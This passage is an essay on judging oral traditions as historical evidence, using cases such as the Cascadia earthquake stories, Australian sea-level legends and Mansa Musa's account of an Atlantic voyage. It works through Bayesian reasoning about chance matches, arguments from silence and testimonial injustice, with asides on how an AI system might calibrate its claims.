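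To turn phrases like "seven generations" into years, Ludwin and colleagues assumed that a generation lasts 15 to 40 years. They also assumed that nobody remembers events from before the age of five or lives past 100, and that an "old" person is at least 40. In 1930, a storyteller named La'bid said that a tale of a great earthquake was seven generations old. That puts the earthquake between 1650, if a generation is 40 years, and 1825, if it is 15. The nine date ranges are 176 years wide on average, and all of them include 1700. Their midpoints average 1690, or 1701 without the earliest and the latest.

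That last figure is so close to the true year partly by luck. The midpoints run from 1557 to 1747, and an average of nine numbers that scattered could easily be 20 years out. Two of the stories date the origin of a mask associated with earthquakes rather than an earthquake, although leaving them out only moves the average to 1696. Some of the stories that mention only a flood could describe tsunamis from distant earthquakes, such as the South American earthquakes whose tsunamis reached Japan in 1730, 1751 and 1780. Any event that a teller born in the 1800s places six or seven generations back will also tend to be dated to around 1700.

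The match is still good evidence of memory. All nine stories were told between 1860 and 1964, and scientists did not work out the date until 1996, so the tellers could not have learned it from geologists. Ludwin and colleagues selected their 40 stories from a pool more than three times as large of known stories about shaking or sea floods, but they chose for clarity, geographical spread and resemblance to a great earthquake, which would not by itself make the dates cluster.

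The fullest account comes from Chief Louis Nookmis of the Huu-ay-aht First Nation on Vancouver Island, who recorded it in 1964 at the age of 84. He thought the land had shaken at night. A big wave then destroyed the people of Pachena Bay, while those at House-Up-Against-Hill survived because they were on high ground. The published translation was too garbled to date the event. Robert Dennis, a descendant of Nookmis who co-wrote the paper, worked with a new translation and found that the recording included the number of generations that had passed since.

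McMillan and Hutchinson (2002) cite archaeological sites in southern Washington and Oregon that sank and were flooded by a tsunami about 300 years ago. Those sites, the trees and the Japanese records are enough to establish that the earthquake happened, even without the stories. But Nookmis is the source for who lived and who died at Pachena Bay. Since the parts of his account that researchers can check have held up, an AI system can reasonably give the part they can't check more credence than it would give the same detail in an untested story.

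Other stories from the region can't be tied to 1700. Many tell of a struggle between Thunderbird and Whale, in which the earth shakes and the waters roll. People were carving these figures long before 1700, and geologists have found signs of at least seven great earthquakes on this coast in the last 3,500 years. The stories may well reflect earthquakes, but nothing in them shows which ones.

### What a match is worth

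The Erebus and the Cascadia dates are convincing because a false account would probably have failed the check. That is not true of every match. Suppose a researcher initially estimates a 10% chance that a story preserves the memory of a certain event, and a real memory would match the outside evidence 95% of the time. If the story matches, the new estimate should depend on how often a story with no memory behind it would also match.

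| Chance that a story without a memory would match | Credence after a match |
|---|---|
| 95% | 10% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 5% | 68% |
| 1% | 91% |

Counting stories gives the same results. Of 1,000 such stories, 100 preserve a memory, and 95 of those match. If chance produces a match half the time, 450 of the other 900 also match, so only 95 of the 545 matching stories preserve a memory. If chance produces a match one time in 20, only 45 of the 900 match, so 95 of the 140 matching stories preserve a memory.

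Flexible interpretation raises the chance of a false match. If one reading of a story has a 5% chance of fitting the geology by accident, and a researcher can try ten independent readings, the chance that at least one fits by accident is 40%. A match then raises the credence from 10% to only 21%, but the published paper may report only the reading that fit.

Leaving out the failures causes a different problem. A reader who sees the 140 striking matches but not the 860 stories that matched nothing cannot tell which row of the table applies.

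### A glacier, a hoard and a volcano

Researchers often have to use geology to date older traditions. At Yakutat in Alaska, people told the anthropologist Frederica de Laguna that the ice had once retreated because some Atna and Eyak people threw a dead dog into a crevasse. In another story, young men jokingly invited the ice to a feast, and it advanced over a village on the west shore of Icy Bay. According to *The Debate over the Trustworthiness of Oral Traditional History*, radiocarbon dates from wood in the glacier's moraines put one retreat at about 1400 and an advance after that. De Laguna concluded in 1958 that geology confirmed the traditions.

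The geological evidence confirmed that the ice had moved as people described. It didn't confirm that the stories were more than 500 years old, because the tellers gave no date and the date of 1400 came only from the wood. On a coast where glaciers advance and retreat repeatedly, a story about a retreat is likely to match at least one of them. De Laguna also found that local statements about the ice in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries agreed completely with the geology. That is stronger evidence, because the statements covered successive stages and could have conflicted with the geology at any of them.

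A failed match between a tradition and the evidence can also mislead. Lord Raglan rejected the story of treasure in the Ribble valley after apparently attributing the coins to the wrong Cnut. If they belong to the earlier king, they fit a burial close to the Danish raid of 911. Raglan also pointed out that one chronicle places the fighting on the Severn, at least eighty miles away, which is still a fair objection to linking the treasure with that raid. But he treated his identification of the coins as certain. If he had allowed even a one in ten chance that it was wrong, he could not have called the story "demonstrably untrue".

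The discovery of the hoard in 1840 is weaker support for the tradition than it looks. England has many legends of buried treasure, and some were bound to come true. It would help to know whether anybody wrote this one down before 1840, because people might have started telling it after the find.

A Fijian story did better, since it suggested an eruption that geologists did not yet believe had happened. On the island of Ono, people tell how their god found a new mountain blocking his view of the sunset and flew to the volcano Nabukelevu to fight the god who lived there. Geologists thought Nabukelevu had last erupted tens of thousands of years ago, long before anyone reached Fiji, and scholars treated the story as myth. Researchers then found broken pottery in a buried soil under several metres of volcanic debris, so people had been living there when the volcano erupted.

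*The selective geography of volcanism in oral traditions* (Franks, Nunn and McCallum, 2024) connects the story with an eruption about 2,500 years ago. The pottery doesn't confirm that link, because the volcano had three active periods in the past 3,000 years and the story could refer to any of them. An AI system should be fairly confident that the story is based on a real eruption, but less confident about which one.

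### Mount Mazama

Crater Lake in southern Oregon fills the hollow left when a volcano, Mount Mazama, collapsed about 7,700 years ago. In a story of the Klamath people, a demon named Llao lived inside the mountain and threw hot rocks at them until the good spirit Skell pulled the mountain down on him. In a longer version, burning ash falls like rain and people take refuge in Klamath Lake. Livo (2018), in *Giiwas/Crater Lake*, thinks such stories very likely go back to people who saw the collapse, which would mean the memory has lasted about 300 generations.

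The written evidence is much thinner than this confidence suggests. According to Crater Lake Institute's *Indian Myths Explaining Geological Occurrences* (1984), an old chief named Lalek told the story to a young man, William Colvig, in 1865. Colvig lost his notes and wrote the story out again in 1892. The folklorist Ella Clark later considered whether he could have picked up some geology in the meantime. She thought not, because nobody published a detailed theory of the collapse until 1897, and because Colvig had an excellent memory and had often told the story to his children. The date is a good argument, but the repeated telling is less reassuring, since he could have changed the story each time he told it.

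Henige adds that the story is missing from several major collections of Klamath myths, and that Theodore Stern, who did extensive fieldwork among the Klamath, could cite only Clark's use of Colvig. Fur traders had also reached the region by the 1820s, so Lalek's generation had already met outsiders. But the geographer Patrick Nunn points out that Klamath guides in the 1880s refused even to look at the lake, and people that wary of a place may not tell every collector about it.

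Lalek's story could also have started without a witness to the collapse. Other volcanoes in the same range erupted within the last few centuries, so people in the region could have known about hot rocks and falling ash. Anyone who had heard of an eruption and then saw a huge hole where a peak should be might conclude that the mountain had fallen in. A reader who thinks there is a one in three chance that people would tell such a story even if no one had seen the collapse should move from 10% to 24%. Archaeological finds place people in the area before the eruption, but this shows only that a memory was possible.

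### Dating stories by the depth of the sea

About 20,000 years ago, during the last ice age, so much water lay frozen on land that the sea was about 120 metres lower than today. It rose as the ice melted and reached roughly its present level around Australia about 7,000 years ago. Aboriginal people in many places tell of a time when land now under the sea was dry. Nunn and Reid (2016), in *Aboriginal Memories of Inundation of the Australian Coast*, collected such stories from 21 locations around the mainland and tried to date them. Their method has four steps:

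1. Find the places that tellers describe as former dry land, such as a crossing to an island.
2. Read the depth of those places from a nautical chart, and estimate the smallest and largest drop in sea level that would make the story's details true.
3. Plot both depths on a published curve of Australian sea levels over time.
4. Read off the most recent period when the sea was that low.

One example is a story about Kangaroo Island, off South Australia, in which two wives run away from the ancestral figure Ngurunduri. He sees them crossing to the island on foot and makes the sea rise and drown them, and they become the small islands now called The Pages. Some tellers mention a strip of land, but most describe a line of boulders where people could walk or wade, and a few say people had to swim in places.

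The passage is 13.5 kilometres wide and reaches depths of more than 30 metres. Nunn and Reid estimate that people without boats could have crossed when the sea was 32 or 33 metres lower, and that a complete land bridge may have emerged at 35 metres. On the sea-level curve, those depths correspond to between 10,080 and 10,950 years ago. If the story dates from then, it would have passed through about 400 tellers, at 25 years per teller.

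| Place | What tellers describe | Drop in sea level (metres) | Age (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bremer Bay | The sea bursts into a coastal lake | 0–3 | "Recent" |
| Brue Reef | People live on an island that is now a reef | 4–10 | 7,250–9,140 |
| Port Phillip Bay | People hunt kangaroos where the bay is now | 8–12 | 7,820–9,300 |
| Kangaroo Island | Two women cross on foot | 32–35 | 10,080–10,950 |
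| Cape Chatham | Women dig roots on a plain | 55–60 | 11,730–13,070 |

Nunn and Reid summarise the stories' ages as 7,250 to 13,070 years. The upper figure comes from Cape Chatham and depends on one legend that a collector published in 1909. Their table goes slightly higher, to 13,310 years, for stories about the Great Barrier Reef near Cairns. It also marks two of the 21 locations as recent. At one of these, Moreton Bay, an old woman said that the passage between two islands had been narrow in her parents' day.

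The stories about Port Phillip Bay, where Melbourne stands, may have a simpler explanation. Sediment seems to have blocked the bay's entrance, and the bay may have dried out between about 2,800 and 1,000 years ago. Nunn and Reid think it possible that most of the local stories refer to that period. An AI system that dated the stories using the 7,820 years in their table would make Nunn and Reid sound more certain than they are.

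### Could the Australian matches have failed?

All the land in these stories was dry 20,000 years ago, as was nearly all the other seabed that is now less than about 120 metres deep. If somebody had invented a story about walking to any island on this shelf, we could still have used the sea-level curve to date it, and a deeper channel would only have made the story seem older.

The chance of a false match is therefore close to 100%. If it is 90%, a match raises a credence from 10% to 10.5%. A reader may have other reasons to start with a higher credence, but the method mostly dates an assumed memory and does little to show that the memory exists.

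People can also infer past events from the landscape. A community that sees an island a few kilometres offshore may conclude, as a geologist would, that the sea cut it off. Nunn and Reid reply that it isn't clear anyone would think a coast had flooded if the sea level had not changed. But they mention a similar error in some Aboriginal stories, which attribute craters to falling meteorites. The craters are hundreds of thousands of years old and formed before people reached Australia. The tellers had apparently seen meteors and connected them with the craters.

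In New Zealand, the sea had separated the islands in the Māori song about Kupe thousands of years before anyone lived there, so the song's account of the land being severed can't be a memory. If the song had come from Australia, it could easily be mistaken for a memory of the rising sea.

Nunn and Reid's best argument is that the stories come from almost every part of the coast, agree on the main event and still fit the local geography. They know of no Aboriginal story in which the sea falls and exposes new land. A single imaginary flood story that spread from one group to another would probably not produce that pattern. But separate communities would produce it if each made the same inference, because they all live beside a coast with islands, reefs and bays.

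Details that nobody can see from the shore would be better evidence. The Indindji people near Cairns say they named a place now under water between Fitzroy Island and the mainland after the trees that grew there. If scientists drilled into the seabed there and found pollen from those trees, the match would be hard to explain without a memory of the place before it flooded. A survey that found a ridge of boulders where the Kangaroo Island story puts one would help for the same reason.

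### Missionaries and the limits of memory

Henige suspects that some of these flood stories come from the Bible. Missionaries in Australia usually began their translations with Genesis, which contains the story of Noah. He finds it strange that a linguist struck by the flood theme in stories from the Melbourne area never seems to have considered this source. The concern applies to Kangaroo Island too, since two of the earliest people to write that story down, Heinrich Meyer in 1846 and George Taplin in 1873, were missionaries.

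Nunn and Reid reply, persuasively, that Noah's flood recedes, while the sea in the Aboriginal stories stays. The Kangaroo Island story also lacks the ark, the forty days of rain and the family that repopulates the world. Contact with missionaries could have added a "terrible flood" to an older story about the crossing, but it doesn't easily explain the crossing itself.

Some scholars doubt that any memory could last so long. Nunn and Reid themselves describe a rough consensus that memories of particular events survive for no more than 500 to 800 years. The anthropologist Basil Sansom argued in 2006 that history did not reach far back in traditional Aboriginal societies. Many communities avoid speaking the names of the dead, for example, which makes long genealogies hard to keep.

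Nunn and Reid accept that some memories disappear quickly, but argue that stories about land are different because people learn them as part of owning it. In the family checking that Reid describes, a man's sister's children judge whether his son tells the stories correctly. Being able to name a drowned place proves a connection to the area, which gives families a reason to remember the name long after the place has vanished, but could also lead them to invent one. Nunn and Reid caution against assuming that present customs existed thousands of years ago, but admit that without some such custom the stories would be "implausibly vulnerable to chance link-breaking".

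In North America the dispute has been broader. The archaeologist Ronald Mason argued in a 2000 journal article, and again in a 2006 book, that Native American oral traditions are too unreliable and too hard to test for archaeologists to build on. The Pawnee historian Roger Echo-Hawk argued in the same journal, also in 2000, that scholars should evaluate oral records alongside archaeology as accounts of a shared past. He proposed that one Arikara narrative summarises human history in the Americas from the first settlement onwards.

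Echo-Hawk is right that scholars should examine a tradition before they reject it, and the Cascadia stories show what they can miss if they don't. But his Arikara example covers so much time in such general terms that many different histories would fit it. Mason's doubts are strongest for such narratives and much weaker for an account like Nookmis's, which includes a place, a time of day and a count of generations.

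### Tasmania and the southern star

Hamacher, Nunn and colleagues (2023), in *The Archaeology of Orality*, tried to solve the problem of easy matches by adding a second clue. Journals from the 1830s contain stories of the Palawa, the Aboriginal people of Tasmania, about rising seas that flooded the land connecting them to the mainland. The stories also mention a bright star in the south. The researchers identified it as Canopus and used both details to date the tradition to the end of the last ice age.

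The University of Melbourne's *Tasmanian Aboriginal oral traditions among the oldest recorded narratives* describes how researchers measured the height of the sea floor in Bass Strait and worked out that people could last have walked across about 12,000 years ago. They then calculated where the star Canopus would have appeared. The Earth's axis slowly wobbles, so the stars shift across the sky over a cycle of about 26,000 years. Canopus was last near the south celestial pole, the point around which the southern sky seems to turn, about 14,000 years ago.

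The flood is weak evidence for the same reason as on the mainland. The star is better evidence, because nobody looking at the sky in the 1830s could have seen that Canopus had once been near the pole. But its value depends on whether the Palawa meant Canopus. Another bright star, Achernar, was close to the pole about 5,000 years ago, and if they meant that one, the same reasoning would give a much later date. Although the two clues draw on different sciences, they aren't fully independent, because both rely on one team's reading of the same few journals.

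### Eruptions that nobody seems to remember

Almost all the cases so far are successes, so they don't show how often oral tradition fails. Franks and colleagues make a rare attempt to find out. They identified 477 volcanoes that erupted memorably in places without writing since the end of the last ice age, and among these they report far fewer remembered eruptions than forgotten ones. They discuss 20 eruptions that have traditions and 20 that apparently have none, but they chose these examples partly to cover the world, so the equal numbers don't mean that half of all eruptions are remembered.

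Some recent eruptions left no known tradition. Raoul Island, between New Zealand and Tonga, had large eruptions between 1650 and 1800, when Māori voyagers were sailing through the region, but Franks and colleagues know of no Māori story about them. They explain other gaps by migration, newcomers with their own traditions, or the death of everyone nearby. These explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the gaps were found. A test would use each population's history to predict which eruptions its people remember, before anyone looked for the stories.

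The number of failures is uncertain too. Franks and colleagues concede that they are more likely to count an eruption as forgotten where few people speak English or few researchers have worked. Some of the missing traditions may exist in languages they did not search. Even so, their count is a reason to start with a low credence in any claim that a story recalls an eruption from thousands of years ago.

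Several of their matches also rely on generous interpretation. They link a story from Java, in which a hero kicks over a boat and it becomes a mountain, to an eruption more than 9,000 years ago. At Kinrara, a volcano in Queensland, the Gugu Badhun people tell of a time when the watercourses caught fire, which does sound like lava flowing down river beds. In another Gugu Badhun story, a witchdoctor stirs up dust and people die in it. Franks and colleagues interpret the dust as poisonous gas and then suggest that a lake had formed in the crater, and each step makes the conclusion less certain.

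Geologists date the last Kinrara eruption to about 7,000 years ago, give or take 2,000. The writer Jason Colavito objects that people have reasoned in a circle, taking the story's age from the volcano and then using the story to confirm the eruption's date. He has a point, since Franks and colleagues write that the stories provide an approximate age for the eruption, although nothing they quote from the stories contains a date.

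Nunn blames much of the disbelief on the "tyranny of literacy", his term for literate people's habit of underrating what others can remember. Language Log's *The tyranny of literacy* (2025) reprints part of his argument, and a reader named Andrew Usher replies that nobody can judge oral tradition as a whole from a few spectacular examples. Both can be right. Scholars have dismissed traditions out of prejudice, as Dickens did with the Inuit, but correcting that prejudice doesn't establish how often a story matches the evidence by chance.

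A model is more likely to have been trained on news stories about these claims than on the original papers, and the news versions are often bolder. Nunn and Reid write that "it can never be proven" that the Australian stories are memories of the rising sea. They date the stories about the Wellesley Islands, in the Gulf of Carpentaria, to between 7,450 and 9,140 years ago. A press release from Nunn's university, *Evidence the oral stories of Australia's First Nations might be 10,000 years old*, dates the islands' last connection to the mainland to at least 10,000 years ago. An AI system that can search should use the paper's figure and explain that it is a date for the flooding of the land, and that the age of the stories is still disputed.

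## What missing records and single sources show

Most of these checks depended on finding physical evidence, such as a ship, a dead cedar or a layer of ash. Often none turns up. Suppose a historian reads the district's files for the 1850s, finds no mention of a flood and concludes that there wasn't one. The strength of this argument from silence depends on how likely a real flood was to leave a record she would find.

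### When silence counts against an event

In 1966 the philosopher John Lange considered when such an argument would be conclusive. The writer of a surviving document must have meant to list every event of a certain kind, and the event must be one the writer would not have overlooked. A burial register nearly meets these conditions. If the flood is said to have drowned forty people and the parish buried six that year, either the river carried off most of the bodies or the death toll is exaggerated. The officer's three lines from 1930 are far from meeting them, because he was settling a boundary and wasn't trying to list disasters.

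Few documents meet Lange's conditions, so he thought historians needed a version of the argument based on probability, though he doubted that anyone could measure the probabilities. Another philosopher, Timothy McGrew, worked out such a version in 2014. According to Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, McGrew asks three questions:

1. If the event happened, how likely is it that the author noticed it?
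2. If the author noticed it, how likely is it that he recorded it?
3. If he recorded it, how likely is it that the record survived and that historians know of it?

Multiplying the three answers gives the chance that a real event reaches historians. If each answer is 90%, that chance is 73%, and a historian who starts out 50% confident that the event happened should drop to 21% if she finds no record of it. If each answer is 67%, the chance is only 30%, and her confidence should drop to 41%.

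From a starting credence of 50%, the calculation needs only one figure, the share of real events of this kind that leave no known record:

credence after finding nothing = share without a record ÷ (1 + share without a record)

If 90% of such floods leave no record, finding no record lowers the credence only to 47%. If 10% leave none, it lowers the credence to 9%. Suppose 100 of 200 suspected floods happened. In the first case, the historian finds no record for 190, of which 90 (47%) were real. In the second, she finds no record for 110, of which 10 (9%) were real.

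Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses the same kind of mathematics to examine the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Taken literally, the motto is wrong, because silence lowers the credence at least slightly whenever a real event had some chance of leaving a record. But a drop from 50% to 47% is too small to matter in most arguments, so the motto is good practical advice where records are thin.

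A Sherlock Holmes story discussed in Duncan (2012), *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, shows the argument from silence at its strongest. A dog in a stable does nothing while somebody takes a racehorse at night. Holmes infers that the dog knew the visitor, because it would almost certainly have barked at a stranger. Human witnesses are less predictable. Pliny the Younger watched Vesuvius erupt in AD 79 and described it in two letters, but he never mentioned the destruction of Pompeii. He was writing about his uncle's death and his own escape.

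John Gibson's long telling of the founding of the Haudenosaunee League includes other wonders but no eclipse. The omission is some evidence against an eclipse, because a telling that long and that full of wonders would probably have mentioned one.

### Silence at second hand

The argument from silence weakens when a historian has only a later writer's description of a lost source. The Victorian critic Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because Eusebius, who described Papias's lost writings about two centuries later, does not mention that he knew them. Milstead points out that a mention would have had to pass through twice as many steps to reach us. Papias had to notice the Gospels, record them and leave a record that survived, and then Eusebius had to do the same with what Papias wrote. If each of the six steps is 95% likely,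 silence lowers a credence of 50% to 21%. If each is 60% likely, silence lowers it only to 49%. An AI system that finds no flood in a summary of an archive has the same problem, because the summary may omit a flood that the archive records.

Several records that omit an event can be stronger evidence against it than one, but only if the omissions are independent. Suppose five officers visited the village between 1850 and 1900, each had a 50% chance of mentioning a flood if there had been one, and none did. If they wrote independently, a credence of 50% that the flood happened falls to 3%. If there is a one in five chance that they all left it out for a shared reason, such as a form with no space for floods, the credence falls only to 18%.

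### Whose events reach the archive

McGrew's questions have different answers for different people. In *Silencing the Past* (1995), the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot argued that silences enter history when people make sources, assemble archives, build narratives and, finally, decide which of those narratives matter.

The account of the village's flood could have dropped out of the written record at any of these stages. The officer left out the song when he wrote his report. A clerk might then have kept the boundary map and thrown away the notebook with the elder's full answer. The historian who quoted the three lines in 1968 may have been writing about colonial administration and left out other material.

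One of Trouillot's examples is Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, an African-born officer in the Haitian Revolution. His rival Henry Christophe had him killed, later became king and built a palace called Sans-Souci nearby. Many writers have connected the name with Frederick the Great's palace at Potsdam and left out the dead officer, so readers learned to associate the name with Potsdam instead of with him.

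Suppose a governor's quarrel has a 90% chance of getting through each of McGrew's three stages, and a villagers' quarrel has a 30% chance. The governor's quarrel would reach historians 73% of the time and the villagers' less than 3% of the time. If a historian is 50% confident that each quarrel happened, then searches one archive and finds no record of either, her confidence should fall to 21% for the governor's quarrel and 49% for the villagers'. A system that treats the two missing records alike will be too quick to deny events in the lives of people whom officials seldom wrote about.

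If officials would have destroyed any record of a massacre, a missing record isn't evidence either way, because it would be missing whether or not the massacre happened. Trouillot's account therefore doesn't make a gap in the records evidence that somebody hid something.

### Events that traditions leave out

Oral traditions also leave out some events that certainly happened. In August 1805 the American explorers Lewis and Clark reached the Lemhi Shoshoni, in what is now Idaho, and bought horses from them. About a century later, according to *The Debate over the Trustworthiness of Oral Traditional History*, Robert Lowie found that the Lemhi had no memory of the visit. Instead, they told of a mythical meeting between Wolf, the father of the Indians, and Iron-Man, the father of the whites.

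Lowie counted this as another failure to recognise an important event. But the expedition is famous mainly for its place in United States history, and for the Lemhi it was a small party of strangers who soon moved on. Lowie also knew only what people chose to tell him, and another family might have told another collector more. Whatever the reason for the gap, anyone who concluded from it that the explorers never came would have been wrong.

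Other communities did remember an explorer. The folklorist York Powell reported in 1904 that hundreds of people in the Hervey Islands, in the South Pacific, performed and remembered traditional dramas that preserved the story of Captain Cook's visit in 1777. Before treating a community's silence as evidence, a historian should therefore ask whether people there had any regular occasion to repeat such a story.

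Lach-Szyrma found no stories about the 1549 rebellion against Protestant reform, which he thought Methodist miners were too embarrassed to mention. He also found none about Perkin Warbeck, a pretender to the throne who raised a revolt in Cornwall in 1497. He thought people had simply forgotten Warbeck once the rivalry between York and Lancaster stopped mattering.

Both explanations are plausible, but he had no way to test them, and age alone might account for both gaps. The stories he did find were about Oliver Cromwell, the battle of Sedgemoor in 1685 and the trials that followed it, all at least ninety years after the rebellion. His explanation would be more convincing if Catholic families in the same area, who had less reason for embarrassment, still told stories about 1549. Without such a comparison, an AI system can report that one collector found no stories and suspected embarrassment,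 but it should not write that the Cornish suppressed the memory.

### One conversation in Cairo

A single record can be quoted, but there is nothing to compare it with. In 1324 Mansa Musa, the ruler of the Mali Empire in West Africa, stopped in Cairo on his pilgrimage to Mecca. An Egyptian official, Ibn Amir Hajib, asked him how he had become king. The only known record of Musa's answer is in *Masālik al-abṣār*, by the scholar al-ʿUmarī.

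Musa said that the previous king believed it was possible to find the far edge of the Atlantic. He sent out 200 ships full of men and another 200 with enough gold, water and food to last for years. Only one ship came back. Its captain reported that the fleet had met a river with a powerful current in the open sea, that the other ships had entered it and vanished, and that he had turned back. The king did not believe him. He prepared 2,000 ships, half of them for supplies, left Musa as his deputy and sailed away. Nobody saw him again, and Musa became king.

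Musa was describing his own lifetime, so this is oral history, and its transmission chain is short. The captain told Musa about the current, Musa told Ibn Amir Hajib, and Ibn Amir Hajib told al-ʿUmarī. Musa himself is the first witness to the king's departure. Most oral traditions pass through many more people, far fewer of whom are named.

The chain still has weak points. Levtzion (1963), in *The Thirteenth- and Fourteenth-Century Kings of Mali*, thinks that al-ʿUmarī almost certainly never met Musa, and dates al-ʿUmarī's writing to between 1342 and 1349, about two decades after the conversation. However, al-ʿUmarī's remark that gold had been cheap for about twelve years suggests that he wrote some of it earlier. The two speakers may also have used an interpreter. Another official told al-ʿUmarī that Musa knew Arabic perfectly but spoke to him only through an interpreter.

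Both Ibn Amir Hajib and a jurist who had met Musa told al-ʿUmarī that Musa's kingdom was about a year's journey long, but a man who had lived there for 35 years said four months. Al-ʿUmarī preferred the resident's figure because he thought Musa had "possibly exaggerated". If Musa did triple the length of his kingdom, his count of 2,000 ships is not reliable either.

### Did the king sail?

Musa also had a motive, because the story explains why he was the rightful king, and only he was in a position to tell it that way. *Africa's Lost Kingdoms* (French, 2019) describes two other explanations from the historian François-Xavier Fauvelle. Musa may have been covering up a disputed succession between branches of the royal family, or he may have wanted to show Mali's devotion to Islam through a king who died carrying the faith across the ocean. The first explanation fits the question Musa was answering.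 The second fits less well, because in al-ʿUmarī's version the king wants to find the edge of the sea and religion plays no part in the voyage.

The captain's report is the best evidence that somebody sailed. French notes that several historians identify the river he described with the Canary Current, which flows west at about Mali's latitude. A storyteller who had never heard from a sailor would be less likely to include it. But coastal fishermen could have known about the current without a royal fleet, so the detail is better evidence that someone had been on the open sea than that this voyage took place.

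No other medieval Arab writer mentions the voyage, and neither does any known West African oral tradition. How much these missing records matter depends on the size of the fleet. A few lost ships could easily leave no other trace, but 2,000 ships would have required vast amounts of timber, and thousands of families would have lost somebody. Suppose a small expedition would leave no other record 90% of the time and a great fleet 30% of the time. The missing records then cut the odds of a great fleet, relative to a small one, to a third of what they were. Some writers suggest that tradition-keepers left the voyage out because they were ashamed of a king who had deserted his throne. This is possible, but it has the same weakness as Lach-Szyrma's theory about the miners.

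### What later versions add

Al-ʿUmarī never names the king who sailed. ADF (2023), a magazine about African security, calls him Abu-Bakr II and reports the voyage as fact. The name comes from a nineteenth-century French translation of the historian Ibn Khaldun, which puts a king called Abu Bakr between Muhammad and Musa. In the Arabic, Abu Bakr is only an ancestor of Musa, and Musa succeeds Muhammad.

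In the same translation, Abu Bakr is a son of the sister of Sundiata, Mali's founder, but in oral tradition he is Sundiata's brother. This conflict led some scholars to underrate Ibn Khaldun. Levtzion showed that the translator had made the mistake and that the Arabic agrees with the oral tradition. A system that trusted the printed translation over the oral tradition would have been wrong about how Abu Bakr was related to Sundiata.

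Even French, who treats the story with caution, uses the name Abu Bakr II. He also writes that the secretary of Cairo's chancery asked Musa the question and wrote down the reply. This leaves out Ibn Amir Hajib, the intermediary, and makes a second-hand report look like a transcript.

Other writers, such as Ivan Van Sertima, have claimed that the fleet landed in the Americas. Al-ʿUmarī reports no landing, and archaeologists have never found a genuine African object from before Columbus in a controlled excavation there. A few exhausted sailors might have left nothing to find, so the lack of objects is stronger evidence against a settlement than against a landing, though there is no positive evidence for either.

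Fauvelle has turned such errors into a teaching exercise. The Collège de France (2026) describes how he presents an introductory text in which almost everything is false, then sorts its statements by how they are false. Some are slightly inexact or falsely precise, some are true only under certain conditions or for part of the period, and others are possible but unproven, or simply wrong. In the retellings of the voyage, "2,000 ships" is falsely precise, the voyage itself is possible but unproven, and "Abu Bakr II" is simply wrong.

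One reasonable set of credences for the parts of the story would be:

| Claim | Credence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Al-ʿUmarī recorded this story | 99% | His text survives |
| Musa told Ibn Amir Hajib something close to it | 90% | A named witness, but a gap of years |
| Mali sent ships into the Atlantic and lost them | 50% | The current, against a single source |
| Musa's predecessor sailed and never returned | 35% | Musa saw him leave, or had a motive to say so |
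| The second fleet had about 2,000 ships | 2% | A round figure from a man who exaggerated |
| The king's name was Abu Bakr | 2% | A translator's mistake |
| Any of the ships reached the Americas | 1% | No evidence of a landing |

These figures are judgments. A reader who trusts Musa less might halve the third and fourth, but that would be no reason to doubt the first two. An AI system that writes "Abu Bakr II sailed into the Atlantic with 2,000 ships" states every part of the story with the same confidence, when only the existence of al-ʿUmarī's text deserves that much.

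### Four reasons for finding nothing

An AI system might find nothing when a user asks what happened to the king's fleet or whether the village really flooded. There are at least four possible reasons.

In some cases **nobody knows** what happened, because no living person remembers and no record survives. The fate of the king's fleet is probably an example, since Musa's account ends with its departure. French thinks modern historical research cannot answer the question.

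**Someone may still know what was never written down.** An old woman in the village may still sing the song that the officer left out of the record, and she may be following rules about who is allowed to hear it.

**A written record exists but has not been digitised.** The officer's notebook may be in a box in a provincial archive, so no model has trained on it and a web search will not find it.

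**The text was in the training data, but the model can't recall it.** Models recall rarely mentioned facts less reliably than common ones, so a model may fail to recall the flood even if it was trained on a page about it.

A model without a search tool usually can't distinguish these cases. Searching helps mainly with the last, because it may find a page that the model was trained on but could not recall. The search may still miss that page if it uses another spelling or language. For example, searching for the Malian king as Abu Bakr, Abubakari or Muhammad could give different results.

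Invented figures for the flood show how little a failed search can rule out. Suppose that 40% of such floods get into writing, half of those records survive, a fifth of the survivors are online, and a search finds three quarters of what is online. Of 100 real floods:

- 60 never reached paper
- 20 reached paper that has since disappeared
- 16 are in records that nobody has digitised
- 1 is online, but the search missed it
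- 3 turn up in the search.

Finding nothing therefore lowers a credence of 50% only to 49%. Searching the web again could recover at most one more of every hundred floods, while searching the archives could recover 16. Asking people in the villages might recover some of the other 80. For a flood in a large city in 1990, each of the four steps might succeed 95% of the time, and finding nothing would then lower the credence from 50% to 16%.

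The system should therefore report where it looked and what that search could have found. For the village, it can say that it found no mention of a flood in the English-language pages it searched, but that it can't rule out an undigitised record or a memory nobody has written down. "There is no record of a flood" is a stronger claim, because it covers archives the system has never seen. "Nobody knows" is stronger still, because it also covers the old woman with the song. A system should say that only when specialists have looked where an answer could be, and it should name them.

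## Whether fairness to oral sources requires equal belief

Suppose a historian hears the old woman in the village sing about the flood, and gives her song less weight than the officer's three lines. He might have a good reason, such as a verse that copies the school booklet. But if he discounts the song simply because he believes that old village women make things up, he wrongs her, even if the song turns out to be false.

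The philosopher Miranda Fricker called this wrong testimonial injustice in a 2007 book. *Equity Bias* (Lockwood, 2026) summarises it as prejudice that leads a listener to unfairly discount a speaker's credibility. One example is a court that considers a poorly paid labourer a less reliable witness than a professor in a suit.

### The argument against discounting oral sources

An AI system could treat every oral source as this historian treats the woman. The argument that this would be unjust has four premises:

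1. People who pass on an oral tradition are testifying about the past.
2. A system that discounts oral sources as a class believes these people less than their evidence warrants.
3. It does so because of prejudice about who they are.
4. Believing people less than their evidence warrants, because of prejudice, is testimonial injustice.

The first premise is true of the elder who told the officer why the village moved. It is less clearly true of a singer at a funeral, who may not be claiming that anything happened. If a language model doubts the officer's page because the words on it came from an elder, the elder loses credibility, and so do the descendants who repeat his account. This is so even though, as a critic could point out, the model only reads pages and never hears the elder or the singer.

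The second premise depends on how often such accounts are true. Suppose half of all oral accounts are true, and a system gives each a credence of 50%. If 80% of the accounts from communities that correct tellers in public are true, but only 20% of those from single informants with land at stake, the system's credence is 30 percentage points too low for the first group and 30 too high for the second. A general discount can be a sensible starting point, but it becomes unwarranted when the system ignores what it knows about a particular teller.

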